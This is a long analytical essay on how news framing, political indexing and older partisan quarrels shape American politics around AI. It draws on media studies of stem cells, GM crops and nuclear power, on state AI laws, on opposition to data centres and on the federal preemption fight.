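Embryonic stem cells can develop into any tissue in the body, but researchers obtained them by destroying human embryos. In 2001 President George W. Bush had to decide whether federal money could pay for the research. In *Framing Science* (2003), Matthew Nisbet, Dominique Brossard and Adrianne Kroepsch studied how the New York Times and the Washington Post covered the subject from 1975 to 2001. They scored each article on each frame: 0 if the frame was absent, 1 if present and 2 if it was the main focus or appeared in the opening. The results are average scores between 0 and 2, not percentages of articles.

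The two papers ran 76 articles on stem cell research in 2000 and nearly 500 in 2001. In the 2001 coverage, political strategy and conflict averaged 1.02, ethics 0.62, scientific background 0.37, and market prospects 0.12. Political and general reporters wrote a quarter of the articles, and a further third ran on the opinion pages. The reporters' stories averaged 1.6 for strategy, which means that most of them led with it. Some technical content survived, since the details of policy and regulation averaged 0.70.

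Nisbet and Huge applied the same scoring to all 767 articles about GM crops that the same two papers published between 1978 and 2004. They looked for nine frames and coded the articles themselves, first using a fifth of them to check that they agreed. The table gives the share of all articles, including opinion pieces, that each kind of reporter wrote.

| Period | Science writers | Business reporters | Political and general reporters | Strategy frame (0 to 2) |
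|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–87 | 38% | 14% | 1% | 0.22 |
| 1998–99 | 15% | 25% | 1% | 0.56 |
| 2000–02 | 9% | 32% | 12% | 0.47 |
| 2003–04 | 4% | 40% | 2% | 0.63 |

Coverage of GM crops did move from the science desk, but mostly to the business desk. Even the StarLink story, which broke in September 2000, didn't change this. An environmentalist called Larry Bohlen had taco shells tested and found StarLink, a GM corn that regulators had approved only for animals. He searched a newspaper database for a receptive reporter and chose Marc Kaufman of the Washington Post. Food companies recalled millions of boxes, and it later emerged that a federal agency had known since 1997 that StarLink had got into human food. Most reporters wrote about the companies and the regulators rather than treating the story as a political cover-up. In 2000 the two papers published 155 articles on GM crops, eight of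 them on the front page, and more than a thousand on the presidential election.

Nisbet and Huge explain this partly by the disputed election, which took up reporters' attention, and partly by the Reagan administration's 1986 decision to leave GM products to existing agencies under existing rules. That decision left Congress with little to fight about, unlike politicians in Europe, where national governments were blocking the same crops.

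The GM crop figures also raise a difficulty for the theory that political reporters bring the strategy frame with them. If they did, the frame should have been strongest when they wrote the most, but it peaked in 2003 and 2004, when they wrote 2 percent of the articles. The Bush administration was then fighting the European Union over trade in GM food, and business reporters and foreign correspondents covered the dispute. When political reporters did write about GM crops, their strategy average was 0.51, close to the 0.46 of business reporters, and they gave more policy background than business or science writers did. On stem cells, political reporters averaged 1.6. Although they wrote only 52 of the GM articles, the difference is large, and it suggests that an open fight among politicians matters more than which desk has the story. The two are hard to separate, though, because editors tend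 to assign political reporters when such a fight starts.

Newspapers can also cover a subject as a contest when politics isn't involved. In 2000 two rival teams were finishing the first map of the human genome, and newspapers covered their work as a race. The New York Times and the Washington Post published 324 articles on the project that year. By 2004 the race was over and the number had fallen to 80, although research continued and many policy questions were still open. AI companies also race one another, so an article about which company is winning doesn't show that AI has become a political story.

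The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, quotes Nisbet as saying that 30 percent of stem cell coverage in 2002 discussed the research in the context of cloning. This created another problem for stem cell research, because readers who disliked the idea of cloned people could easily come to dislike stem cell research too, even though it was a different kind of research.

### Nuclear power from 1945 to Chernobyl

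These studies follow two newspapers. William Gamson and Andre Modigliani looked at a wider range of American media in *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (1989): television news, newsmagazines, editorial cartoons and syndicated opinion columns. They compared what appeared around major events, from the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945 to the Chernobyl accident in 1986, and sorted it into "packages", each made up of a frame and the slogans, images and metaphors that usually go with it.

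| Package | Central idea |
|---|---|
| Progress | Nuclear power is part of technological development and economic growth |
| Energy independence | It frees the country from foreign oil |
| Devil's bargain | It brings real benefits now and a terrible price later |
| Runaway | People have built something they cannot control |
| Public accountability | Companies profit from it and nobody makes them answer for the risks |
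| Not cost-effective | It costs more than it is worth |
| Soft paths | Society should choose conservation and small, renewable sources instead |

The progress package had almost no competition until the late 1960s. People worried about atomic weapons but saw atomic electricity as the peaceful alternative. When part of the Fermi reactor near Detroit melted in 1966, the national media took little notice. No well-known package yet existed that would have given the accident a larger meaning.

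Environmental groups and other critics offered several ways of interpreting nuclear power in the 1970s, and after the oil embargo of 1973 supporters could argue that it offered energy independence. Big Think's *Going Nuclear*, in which Nisbet summarises this history, reports that public accountability and runaway technology became the main interpretations after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Time magazine put the reactor on its cover with the words "Nuclear Nightmare". Reporters then looked for construction flaws and bad management at other plants.

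The older packages persisted. From 2001, George W. Bush's administration revived the energy independence package, and supporters of nuclear power later added that reactors produce electricity without carbon emissions. Ainsworth (2026), a doctoral dissertation at York University in Canada, examines how nuclear power came to be presented as necessary for decarbonisation after decades of being presented as a catastrophic risk.

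Before Three Mile Island, about 60 percent of Americans supported building more nuclear plants and about 30 percent opposed it. Gamson and Modigliani noted that support had begun to decline before the accident, as critical packages became more common in the coverage. Support fell further after the accident and partly recovered once the burst of publicity was over. Throughout, people were more willing to accept nuclear power in general than a plant in their own community. Similarly, the New Jersey residents disliked data centres more the closer the centres were to them.

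They treated media discourse and public opinion as parallel systems, and did not conclude that the media had caused these changes. In their account, journalists construct meanings from the material that officials and activists give them, and members of the public construct their own from the news, experience and conversation. This view is close to Sperber's account of communication, and it is hard to test because influence can run either way.

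The Los Angeles Times (1994) quotes the sociologist Alan Mazur as writing that opposition to risky technologies "rises and falls with the volume of reporting". On this view, heavy coverage frightens people even if it is balanced. The recovery in support after Three Mile Island fits his claim, but in the 1950s magazines and newspapers wrote a good deal about atomic power and opposition stayed low. The amount of coverage probably matters most when readers already know a story in which the technology goes wrong.

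The same newspaper article quotes the journalist Henry Fairlie, who wrote in 1989 that nuclear power in America had been "almost paralyzed". The article itself puts most of the blame on "scare coverage". This overstates the effect of the coverage, because utilities had stopped ordering reactors before the accident.

Much of the language about AI fits these packages. People who promise a boom from data centres use the progress package, people who blame billionaires for electricity bills use public accountability, and people who warn of AI systems that nobody can control use runaway. In coverage of nuclear power, runaway became a main package after years of organised criticism and a frightening accident. Even then, news stories also used public accountability, which doesn't depend on a prediction about the future.

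### The news follows disagreement among officials

The political scientist W. Lance Bennett offered a different explanation of what gets into the news. In *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States* (1990), he proposed that journalists "index" the range of views in news stories and editorials to the range in mainstream government debate. If prominent officials disagree, reporters quote both sides, along with outside experts and campaigners who share those views. If officials agree, outside critics mostly drop out of the coverage, even when polls show that the public is on their side.

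He thought journalists do this without an explicit rule. The practice is quick, and they can defend it as respect for elected representatives. He once challenged Tom Brokaw, the anchor of NBC's evening news, because the network had nearly stopped covering El Salvador after Congress agreed on a policy there in 1984. Brokaw asked what the media were supposed to do once Congress had fallen silent.

Bennett tested the idea on the New York Times's coverage of Nicaragua. President Ronald Reagan wanted to fund the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, and for three years a majority in the House of Representatives resisted him. The House gave in in June 1986, after a campaign that accused its members of being soft on communism. Bennett's coders read summaries of 2,148 news articles and opinion pieces from January 1983 to October 1986, and recorded who expressed an opinion on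 the policy and what that opinion was. Of the 889 opinions in news stories, 604 came from American government officials or institutions, and only 139 came from other Americans, many of them presidential candidates. Of the 139, 30 were references to polls.

After the House gave in, opposition from outside government almost disappeared from the Times, although most Americans still opposed the policy and three regular columnists kept attacking it. The paper had a reputation as liberal, so this was a demanding test. However, the period studied after the vote was less than four months, and reporters may lose interest in any question that Congress has just settled.

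Journalists showed the same habit when Wisconsin repealed its ban on new nuclear plants in 2016. They told researchers that they had considered the repeal a non-issue and had reported only the passage of the bill. Most of the sources and framing in the coverage came from supporters of the repeal.

If Bennett is right, reporters will probably quote a wider range of people about AI when influential officials disagree over it, but the people they add will probably agree with one of the official sides. A dispute between the White House and state legislators over who may regulate AI would bring in lawyers, company lobbyists and consumer groups. People who want to halt AI development would get less coverage until someone with power over the outcome agreed with them. Senator Sanders's support for a pause helps them, though Bennett thought reporters pay less attention to isolated politicians than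 to those who can affect the result. He also observed that people outside the official range tend to get into the news through protests and crimes, which make them look bad. This would happen if a reporter mentioned the movement to stop AI only because of the attack on Sam Altman's house.

The theory also predicts that coverage can shrink because politicians agree. By November 2026, many candidates in both parties opposed data centres. If they continue to agree, reporters will have less conflict to write about, whether or not companies keep building them.

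Indexing may not fully apply to AI, for two reasons. Bennett excluded elections, when reporters use polls and outside voices more freely, and much of the political news about AI in 2026 was election news. He also assumed that officials are the main source of daily news, but companies have often been the main source for news about AI.

### What researchers have measured about AI

*An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), by J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, examined 760 articles about AI from six British news outlets in the first eight months of 2018. Nearly 60 percent of the articles were about companies' products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, about six times as many as came from government. Right-leaning outlets wrote more about economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning outlets wrote more about discrimination and privacy. American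 coverage was similar. *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (2019), by Ching-Hua Chuan and colleagues, found that business and technology were the main topics in five large newspapers between 2009 and 2018, and that the papers mentioned benefits more often than risks.

This was the specialist stage that Nisbet and Huge describe. The clearest evidence of a change afterwards comes from *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2025), by Igor Ryazanov, Carl Öhman and Johanna Björklund. They collected 5,846 articles from widely read English-language news sites, published in the roughly six months before and after ChatGPT's release, and used software to identify who was doing what in more than 49,000 sentences. Coverage rose tenfold. Experts and political leaders became more central to it, and articles linked AI with danger more often.

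So politicians were appearing in AI coverage by the spring of 2023. But mentioning a president's meeting with AI executives is different from reporting on which party is winning, and the study did not measure that second kind of coverage, known as the strategy frame. The study period also ended before AI had become much of a partisan dispute in the United States.

Mowafak Allaham, Kimon Kieslich and Nicholas Diakopoulos compared the AI risks reported by news outlets in 27 countries in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025). Broad harms to society received the most coverage, followed by legal and rights-related risks. Existential risk ranked fifth of six categories, and environmental risk ranked last. The mix varied with an outlet's political leaning. Environmental risk's low ranking already seems out of date after a year of American campaigns about electricity and water.

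Researchers have studied legislators less. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 1,889 mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries in 2024, up from 1,557 the year before. A count like this measures attention but doesn't show whether a mention was a technical question or an attack on the other party.

In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024), Daniel Schiff compared about five million Twitter messages from the public with messages about AI from members of Congress between 2017 and 2020. He found that public attention to AI tended to come before congressional attention. When he separated the messages by how they framed AI, the public led only on its economic side, not on ethics. This partly contradicts the idea that officials set the terms of debate and everyone else follows, although one group's messages can precede another's without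 causing them.

Germany's debate about AI was still taking shape in the same years. Researchers coded 1,035 statements about AI from newspapers, parliamentary debates and a government consultation between November 2017 and November 2019. People emphasised somewhat different problems and remedies in each setting, but their priorities became more alike over the two years. The researchers took this as a sign that a specialised policy community might be forming. If so, the debate was settling within a group of experts and officials rather than spreading beyond one.

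Researchers have observed the first part of the predicted shift for AI. Coverage has grown greatly and includes more about politicians and danger. The second part, in which political reporters take over and coverage of political strategy displaces the technical background, is still an assumption. None of these studies covers the 2026 campaign or compares what different news desks wrote.

Headlines after the midterms look like strategy coverage, but they are poor evidence of a lasting change because reporters always write about winners after an election. CBS News reported that data centres "were not winners", and Reason replied that it had been "a data center election after all". Researchers could get better evidence by scoring AI articles from 2022 to 2026 as Nisbet and his colleagues did. They would also record each reporter's desk and separate contests between politicians from races between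 companies. Months with no election would be the most informative, because political reporters would then have to choose AI over other subjects.

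## How AI is attached to older political quarrels

The arguments over nuclear power resembled ones that people had been having about other industries for decades. Many political scientists think a new issue seldom creates a new division, because politicians and voters fit it into the divisions they already have.

Politicians have practical reasons to attach AI to older quarrels. Voters tend to trust one party more than the other on a given issue, which political scientists call issue ownership. A party gains when people see a new problem as an example of an issue it owns. A senator who has attacked large corporations for thirty years also has speeches, allies and donors ready for an argument about AI companies, but would have to start from scratch in a debate about how to test whether an AI system is safe.

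### Leicht's prediction, and evidence from 33 parliaments

Leicht applies this to AI in *Seductive Salience*. He expects politicians who notice that AI is becoming a big issue to look for the best way to link it to causes they already champion. So Sanders, a lifelong critic of corporations, calls for a pause. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator hostile to the big technology companies, attacks AI developers. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, turns its dispute with Anthropic into a cultural crusade.

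If Leicht is right, AI's political standing will depend on two things that have little to do with AI: whether politicians find it a better way to make their main point than whatever else is in the news, and how people feel about the underlying issue, such as the economy. Support for regulating AI could fall during a boom even as the systems became more dangerous, or rise in a recession that AI did nothing to cause. He thinks the fate of Sanders's proposals will depend much more on what Americans think of democratic socialism than on any technical question.

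He also expects the harms to be easier to see than the benefits. Faster economic growth is spread thinly across a whole country, and few people would credit AI for it, but people in a town notice when an office closes.

Leicht supports this with examples of politicians, and doesn't measure whether opinion about AI follows prices or unemployment. Testing that properly would take several years of polls, preferably including a recession. But there is now good evidence about how politicians choose their positions. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1.5 million speeches given in 33 national parliaments, including the US Congress, between January 2023 and April 2026. They used a language model to find the 5,317 speeches that connected AI with work, and to record whether each speaker described AI as a threat or an opportunity and what the speaker wanted done about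 it.

About nine in ten radical-left speeches that took a clear view described AI as a threat to work. Conservative, liberal, Christian democratic and radical-right speakers described it as an opportunity in 80 to 86 percent of their speeches that took a clear view. Social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities about equally often.

Radical-right parties talk about AI in terms of national competitiveness and the danger of falling behind, which are familiar subjects for nationalists. Earlier research found that workers exposed to automation are more likely to support these parties, so if parties simply responded to how a technology affects their voters, the radical right should be warning about AI. The demands for regulation were often old ones too. The largest group, 36 percent, concerned copyright and the protection of creative work and the media.

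These positions may not last. Speeches about AI and work made up less than 1 percent of all speeches even in 2026, and few voters had yet lost a job to AI. Chueri and Törnberg say that visible job losses could change the pattern, including on the radical right.

### A split among elites, and slower sorting among voters

The American political scientist Kyle Saunders, in *AIPolitics 18* (May 2026), argued that AI has created a new division among elites, by which he means donors, party staff, officials and policy specialists. In his account, American parties divided mainly over economics in 1960. By 2024 the main division was between educated cosmopolitans and populists, and education predicted a person's side better than income, race or religion did. Disagreement over AI does not follow that division, so each party has elites on both sides of the AI debate.

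| | Critical of AI or its companies | Favourable to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Bernie Sanders, Elizabeth Warren, the former competition regulator Lina Khan | The investor Reid Hoffman, Ritchie Torres, Alex Bores |
| Republicans | Josh Hawley, Steve Bannon, Marsha Blackburn | Vice President JD Vance, the White House adviser David Sacks, the investor Marc Andreessen |

Saunders chose the names and invites readers to dispute them. He counts Bores as pro-AI because Bores proposed sharing AI's profits with the public. This is odd, because the industry's super PAC campaigned against Bores. Bores also promoted safety laws, and a single scale from "pro" to "anti" doesn't fit someone who wants AI developed under strict rules well.

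The economist Arnold Kling, in *Comments on Kyle Saunders*, objected that AI matters only to the college-educated core of the Democratic Party. He reasons that a degree used to promise a secure office job, and that people who doubt that promise attack the technology that threatens it. Even for them, AI joins what Kling calls the "Omnicause" rather than becoming a separate cause. This bundle already includes opposition to Trump, to immigration enforcement and to Israel. He predicts that anyone who praises AI at the 2028 Democratic convention will be booed out of the hall, while a Republican audience would listen politely to either side.

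Saunders replied in *AIPolitics 19* that he agreed about voters. He had written in January that AI would sort into party politics through existing coalitions, as trade and immigration had. He cited spring polling in which about 20 percent of Democrats viewed AI favourably and 56 percent unfavourably, while Republicans split evenly at 33 percent each. But he also noted that older white Democrats are the most hostile, while younger Democrats, whose degrees are arguably more exposed, are slightly more favourable, which he saw as a problem for Kling's explanation.

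Saunders thinks the split among elites could reach voters in two ways. One is a rise in unemployment of about two percentage points that people clearly blame on AI, a threshold he takes from the political scientist Andy Hall. The other is electricity bills. He thought resentment of data centres was already strongest in rural and Republican areas, citing Festus, Missouri, where voters threw out half the city council over a data centre. If either of these happens and voters still haven't divided over AI within an election or two, he says, he will have exaggerated the importance of a quarrel among donors.

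The November votes count against Kling's claim that only educated Democrats care about AI, because conservative towns in Ohio were among those that rejected data centres. Kling could answer that those voters were thinking about land and bills and never cared much about AI. But then AI would again have been absorbed into an older quarrel, this time one that Republicans and Democrats share.

### Why early state laws stayed bipartisan

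Attaching AI to an older quarrel doesn't always divide the parties, and some legislators have chosen carefully which quarrel to attach it to. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) uses a survey of state legislators and four case studies to examine how American states made AI law from 2019 to 2022, before most people had heard of ChatGPT.

In December 2021, researchers emailed all 7,355 state legislators they could identify, and 129 offices in 44 states answered, a response rate of about 2 percent. Republicans made up 65 percent of the sample, compared with 54 percent of all legislators. Sixty-five percent of respondents wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties. Seventy-six percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern.

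The parties differed more over particular remedies and uses. Sixty-seven percent of Democrats favored formal government regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. Fifty-one percent of Democrats thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 18 percent of Republicans. The parties were closer on self-driving cars, with 28 percent of Democrats and 31 percent of Republicans saying the risks outweighed the benefits.

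The sample had only about 43 Democrats, so the survey could easily miss a moderate difference between the parties. Legislators who answer an email about AI may also be unusually interested in it. The case studies therefore matter more, and they cover five of the six laws regulating AI that states passed in those years.

| Law | What it requires | Main problem in the debate | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
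| Idaho, 2019 | Public access to the workings of software that assesses defendants before trial | Secrecy, after an argument about racial bias | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | Notice and consent when AI reviews a video job interview | Privacy and transparency | Both parties in favour |
| Illinois, 2021 | Reports on applicants' race when AI alone decides who gets an interview | Racial bias | Some Republicans against |
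| Colorado, 2021 | Insurers test their pricing for discrimination | Racial bias | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022 | A pause on new facial recognition for police and schools, with interim rules | Several, including bias | Republicans divided |

Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can set the parties against each other, which they call partisan triggers.

- **The definition of the problem.** Supporters of the Idaho bill first said that the software could be racially biased. Opponents denied it, or called it a theoretical problem. The Republican sponsor, Greg Chaney, then argued that at a minimum people should be able to see how the software worked, and dropped a requirement to show that it was free of bias. The bill passed unanimously.
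- **The policy tool.** In Illinois both parties accepted a duty to tell applicants about AI. Two years later some Republicans objected to a duty to collect statistics, even though the bill had no means of enforcing it.
- **The people who take part.** In the Colorado insurance debate, ten insurance associations faced twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups, and no academics testified. A year later six academics supported the facial recognition bill and only two witnesses opposed it.
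- **The policy subsystem.** Legislators bring the habits of an existing policy area with them. Colorado's facial recognition bill covered schools as well as police, which kept it from becoming another argument about crime.

Legislators and campaigners can deliberately pursue a goal in whichever existing policy area offers the most favorable political conditions, which Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping". This resembles the venue change that Baumgartner and Jones described, but venue change moves a decision to a different institution, while subsystem shopping changes the kind of problem people think they are deciding. For example, the same committee can treat facial recognition as a policing matter or an education matter.

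Commercial interests helped too. The trade group for companies that insure bail helped draft the Idaho bill, because software that recommends releasing defendants without bail threatens its members' business. Republicans often listen to established companies, and here those companies wanted regulation. AI developers, by contrast, were new to state politics. One of the two witnesses against Colorado's facial recognition bill came from Clearview AI, which was founded in 2017 and had little lobbying experience.

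Early AI laws stayed bipartisan because few people had settled positions, neither party was closely associated with the subject, and the rules were mild. Jacobson and colleagues think bipartisan agreement became harder as AI became tied to issues already associated with one party or the other, developers' lobbying became better organised, and legislators moved from notice and consent to stronger rules. They also suspect the early agreement was partly false, because some Democrats saw a notice requirement as a first step, while some Republicans may have seen it as a way to avoid further steps.

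The study explains convincingly how the laws passed, but it is weaker evidence that the opportunity for bipartisan laws has since ended. Its survey and cases end in 2022, and it left out failed bills, including any that failed because of partisan conflict. In Colorado, the bipartisan vote came a year after the party-line one, so the subject and the witnesses mattered more than the passage of time. Bipartisan laws have also continued to pass. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) reports one in Connecticut in May 2026, covering employment, consumer systems and services for young people.

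### The main frames of 2025 and 2026

By 2026, politicians had many more quarrels to choose from than the state legislators of 2019.

| Frame | Older quarrel | Who uses it | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Workers against employers, and factories lost to foreign trade | Sanders, labour unions | Worker protections, retraining, slower adoption |
| Power bills and data centres | The cost of living, and outside companies against small towns | Residents' groups, candidates of both parties | Charge developers the full cost, or ban building |
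| Children | Parents against social media companies | Blackburn, state legislators of both parties | Safety rules for chatbots |
| Corporate power | Monopolies and "Big Tech" | Warren and Khan, Hawley and Bannon | Block mergers, or remove legal protections for online platforms |
| The race with China | National security and trade | Sacks, Vance, technology companies | One light national standard, or limits on chip exports |
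| Loss of control | No close match | AI safety researchers, Sanders | Outside audits, a pause, a treaty |

Some of the links between AI and older political quarrels predate the present debate. In the Twitter posts that Schiff studied from 2017 to 2020, people were already discussing AI as an economic, geopolitical and ethical issue. Power bills became a prominent issue only when companies began building data centers on a large scale.

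Politicians don't always propose remedies that match how they frame AI. Sanders published a report in October 2025 warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs within a decade. A few months later, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a federal moratorium on new AI data centres, which would slow the whole industry but offer no specific help to workers who have been replaced. Proposals for such help are rare elsewhere too. In the parliaments that Chueri and Törnberg studied, income support and other compensation made up 2.3 percent of the remedies speakers mentioned, compared with 55.2 percent for investment in AI and help with adopting it.

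Child safety is the easiest frame for both parties to share, since neither supports chatbots that harm children, so politicians use it for different ends. Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, uses it to argue for stricter rules. The White House put child safety and electricity costs near the front of its March 2026 proposal to override many state AI laws. AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) described the proposal as apparently designed to appeal to members of both parties who were wary of AI.

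Hawley and Khan sound alike on corporate power, but Saunders points out that they want different laws. Khan tried to stop mergers, while Hawley wants to change the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Voters also seem to dislike "Big Tech" as a category more than the companies whose products they use. Saunders cites a November 2025 poll in which the seven largest American technology companies had an average net favourability of plus 34, while "Big Tech" scored minus 2.

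Rivalry with China can support more than one policy. *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports Sacks's argument that fifty different sets of state rules would jeopardise America's lead. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of both parties cited the same rivalry that month in demanding tighter limits on what American companies may sell, after reports of suspected Chinese intelligence activity around the chipmaker Nvidia. Trump has also blamed China for Americans' hostility to data centres.

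The fear of losing control of AI fits least easily into older political quarrels, because neither party has a traditional position on machines that escape human direction. Politicians who take it up usually combine it with a more familiar issue. Leicht thinks it appealed to Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez because they already argued that unrestrained corporations threaten humanity.

But specialists in Congress have also drafted legislation on the idea without any such quarrel. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill that would make the largest developers hire independent auditors every six months. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the bill sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over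 $1 billion in property damage. The risks covered include harmful action by an AI system without meaningful human oversight. Most voters have probably never heard of the draft, which may have made it easier for the two to agree.

### Why data centres drew so much of the anger

Most of what people dislike about AI is hard to protest against. Data centres are an exception because residents can attend a hearing on rezoning a field, whereas a software company's plan to automate office work gets no such hearing. The newsletter Gradient Flow describes a data centre complex in Port Washington, Wisconsin, that is about two miles long. Neighbours can also hear it humming.

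The people near a data centre live with its drawbacks, while its benefits go mostly to distant users and companies. A car factory has workers and suppliers to defend it, and a solar farm has environmentalists. Once built, a data centre employs few people, so its main defenders are developers, utilities and AI companies, none of which the public trusts much. A data centre can bring in a lot of money for local government. Gradient Flow reports that Microsoft expected to pay about $19.6 million in property tax in 2026 to Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, a village of around 28,000 people. But residents who already distrust a company may see a large payment as an attempt to buy their consent.

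People who oppose data centres often have reasons for suspicion that predate AI. The electronics manufacturer Foxconn promised Wisconsin 13,000 jobs in return for public support and created closer to 1,000. In Janesville, also in Wisconsin, General Motors closed a plant and left contamination that would cost an estimated $30 million to clean up. In Pennsylvania, which lost much of its steel, clothing and furniture industries in the 1980s and 1990s, the Democratic congressional candidate Paige Cognetti ran an advertisement that began "Big companies have come before" and ended with data centres. *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states* (Garekar, 2026) describes how the advertisement linked worries about jobs and technology companies to local distrust of promised prosperity.

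Developers added to the distrust by asking local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements. Some officials could not tell residents who was building, how large the project was or how much power it would use, and rumours spread. In *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, community resistance and secrecy accounted for 35 percent of the opposition sorted into themes, while political opposition, including Sanders's call for a pause, accounted for 13 percent. One post complained that officials in New Brunswick, Canada, were warning of power shortages while encouraging a 400-megawatt data centre. Reddit users are not typical citizens, but the result agrees with the August survey in which few opponents mentioned distrust of AI.

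The complaint about electricity bills is the best test of Leicht's idea that a story can succeed whether or not its facts are right. In *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026), Watten, Bistline and Blanford estimate that data centres slightly lowered average American electricity rates between 2015 and 2024. They find that the average residential price fell by about 0.4 percent for every 10 percent increase in a state's data-centre capacity. They attribute this to the high fixed costs of lines and substations. Households help pay these costs through their rates, and a large new customer spreads them over more electricity.

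States with cheap power may attract data centres, so simply comparing power prices across states would mislead. Watten and colleagues instead used the length of interstate highway that a 1947 federal plan gave each state. Planned highway length predicts where data centres went only moderately well. The researchers also assume that it has no other effect on power prices once population and economic output are taken into account, which is open to question. The lead author also works at the Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities fund.

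Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't show that voters in 2026 were wrong. The data stop before the largest wave of construction, and Watten and colleagues warn that shortages of generating capacity could reverse the effect. A statewide average can also hide a rise in one utility's area. But many people were certain that data centres had raised their bills when the evidence was at best mixed. Their bills had gone up while a huge data centre, owned by a company they distrusted, was being built nearby.

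Candidates of both parties responded with remedies that didn't follow party lines. In June 2025 Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, was promoting a $20 billion Amazon investment. By August 2026 he had announced binding rules on developers' electricity costs, water use and transparency. His Republican opponent, Stacy Garrity, went further, promising a statewide moratorium. New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a one-year moratorium on large new data centres, while Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, asked for an audit of data-centre development. Communities' old quarrel with outside companies has supporters in both parties, so linking AI to it made AI a bigger political issue without dividing the parties further.

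### The alliance against a moratorium on state laws

In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tried to use that year's budget bill to stop states from regulating AI. His opponents included Democrats, Republican governors, child-safety groups, musicians and people who fear human extinction. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, did much to defeat the plan by abandoning a compromise she had negotiated with Cruz. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the plan from the bill. The margin overstates how much senators agreed, because the plan had already failed by then and even Cruz voted to remove it.

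Most members of this alliance brought a quarrel they already had, so it is weaker evidence against absorption than it first appears. Republican governors defended the powers of the states, and musicians in Blackburn's Tennessee wanted to keep a state law against AI imitations of their voices. Parents' groups had been fighting social media companies for years. Only the combination was new, since no existing division in American politics puts these groups on one side. Leicht argues that the alliance worked because its members only had to share a dislike of the moratorium or of Cruz. He expects them to split when they have to say what the law should be.

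They have stayed together longer than that might suggest, partly because their opponents kept trying to override state laws. Those opponents failed again in late 2025, when they tried to add preemption, as lawyers call it, to the annual defence bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to sue states over "burdensome" AI laws, and some of his supporters joined the Democrats in objecting. Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump's national AI standard* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a centre-right think tank, on the main objection to the original moratorium: "you can't preempt something with nothing."

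The White House and its allies then looked for ways to reduce opposition to preemption. Trump's order had already said that federal legislation should spare state laws on child safety and data-centre infrastructure, and the March proposal also let local authorities decide where data centres could be built. According to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption of State AI*, House Republican leaders also hoped to add preemption to a package of bills on children's online safety. This is subsystem shopping at the national level, because it moves an unpopular measure into a policy area where both parties want to pass legislation.

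Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, and Alan Butler, who runs a privacy group, both still opposed broad federal preemption at a Washington panel on 1 December 2026, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, and keep fraud, deepfakes and children's safety for the states. Butler instead wants Congress to match the strongest protections that any state has adopted.

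Trahan's latest version of her bill with Obernolte is closer to Butler's position because it would let a state law stand if that law protects people more than the federal one does. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who decides whether a state's law is "more protective", which the allies did not have to settle while they were only blocking other people's plans.

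## Which messages spread and which move people to act

People may share a message about AI, believe it, or act on it, for instance by signing a petition or changing their vote. They may do one of these without doing the others. Someone can share a joke about killer robots without believing in them, and someone who expects machines to destroy humanity may never write to a senator.

### What people share

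Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, examined 563,312 Twitter messages about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They counted "moral-emotional" words, such as "kill" and "compassion", which carry both a moral judgement and a feeling. Messages got about 20 percent more retweets for each such word they contained. The increases multiply, so a message with three such words would get about 73 percent more than a similar message with none.

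Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, reproduced this result on the original data and then applied the method to six other collections of tweets, about subjects such as COVID-19, the #MeToo movement and the Brexit referendum. Tweets with more moral-emotional words were shared more in only two of the six, and in one of those two the effect disappeared once they accounted for factors such as an account's number of followers. They then counted how often the letters X, Y and Z appeared in each tweet. Tweets with more of these letters were shared more in four of the six collections, and in five the letters predicted sharing better than moral-emotional words did. The letters are not a plausible reason to share a tweet, but in a very large set of messages researchers can find a statistically significant link between sharing and almost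 anything.

Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, ran a preregistered analysis of 849,266 messages and found 15 percent more sharing per word. When they pooled 27 studies from five laboratories, the estimate was 12 percent, with a margin of error from 6 to 19 percent. The pattern is real but smaller than it first appeared. Pooling doesn't answer Burton's main complaint, though, because people who use moral language online may differ in other ways from people who don't.

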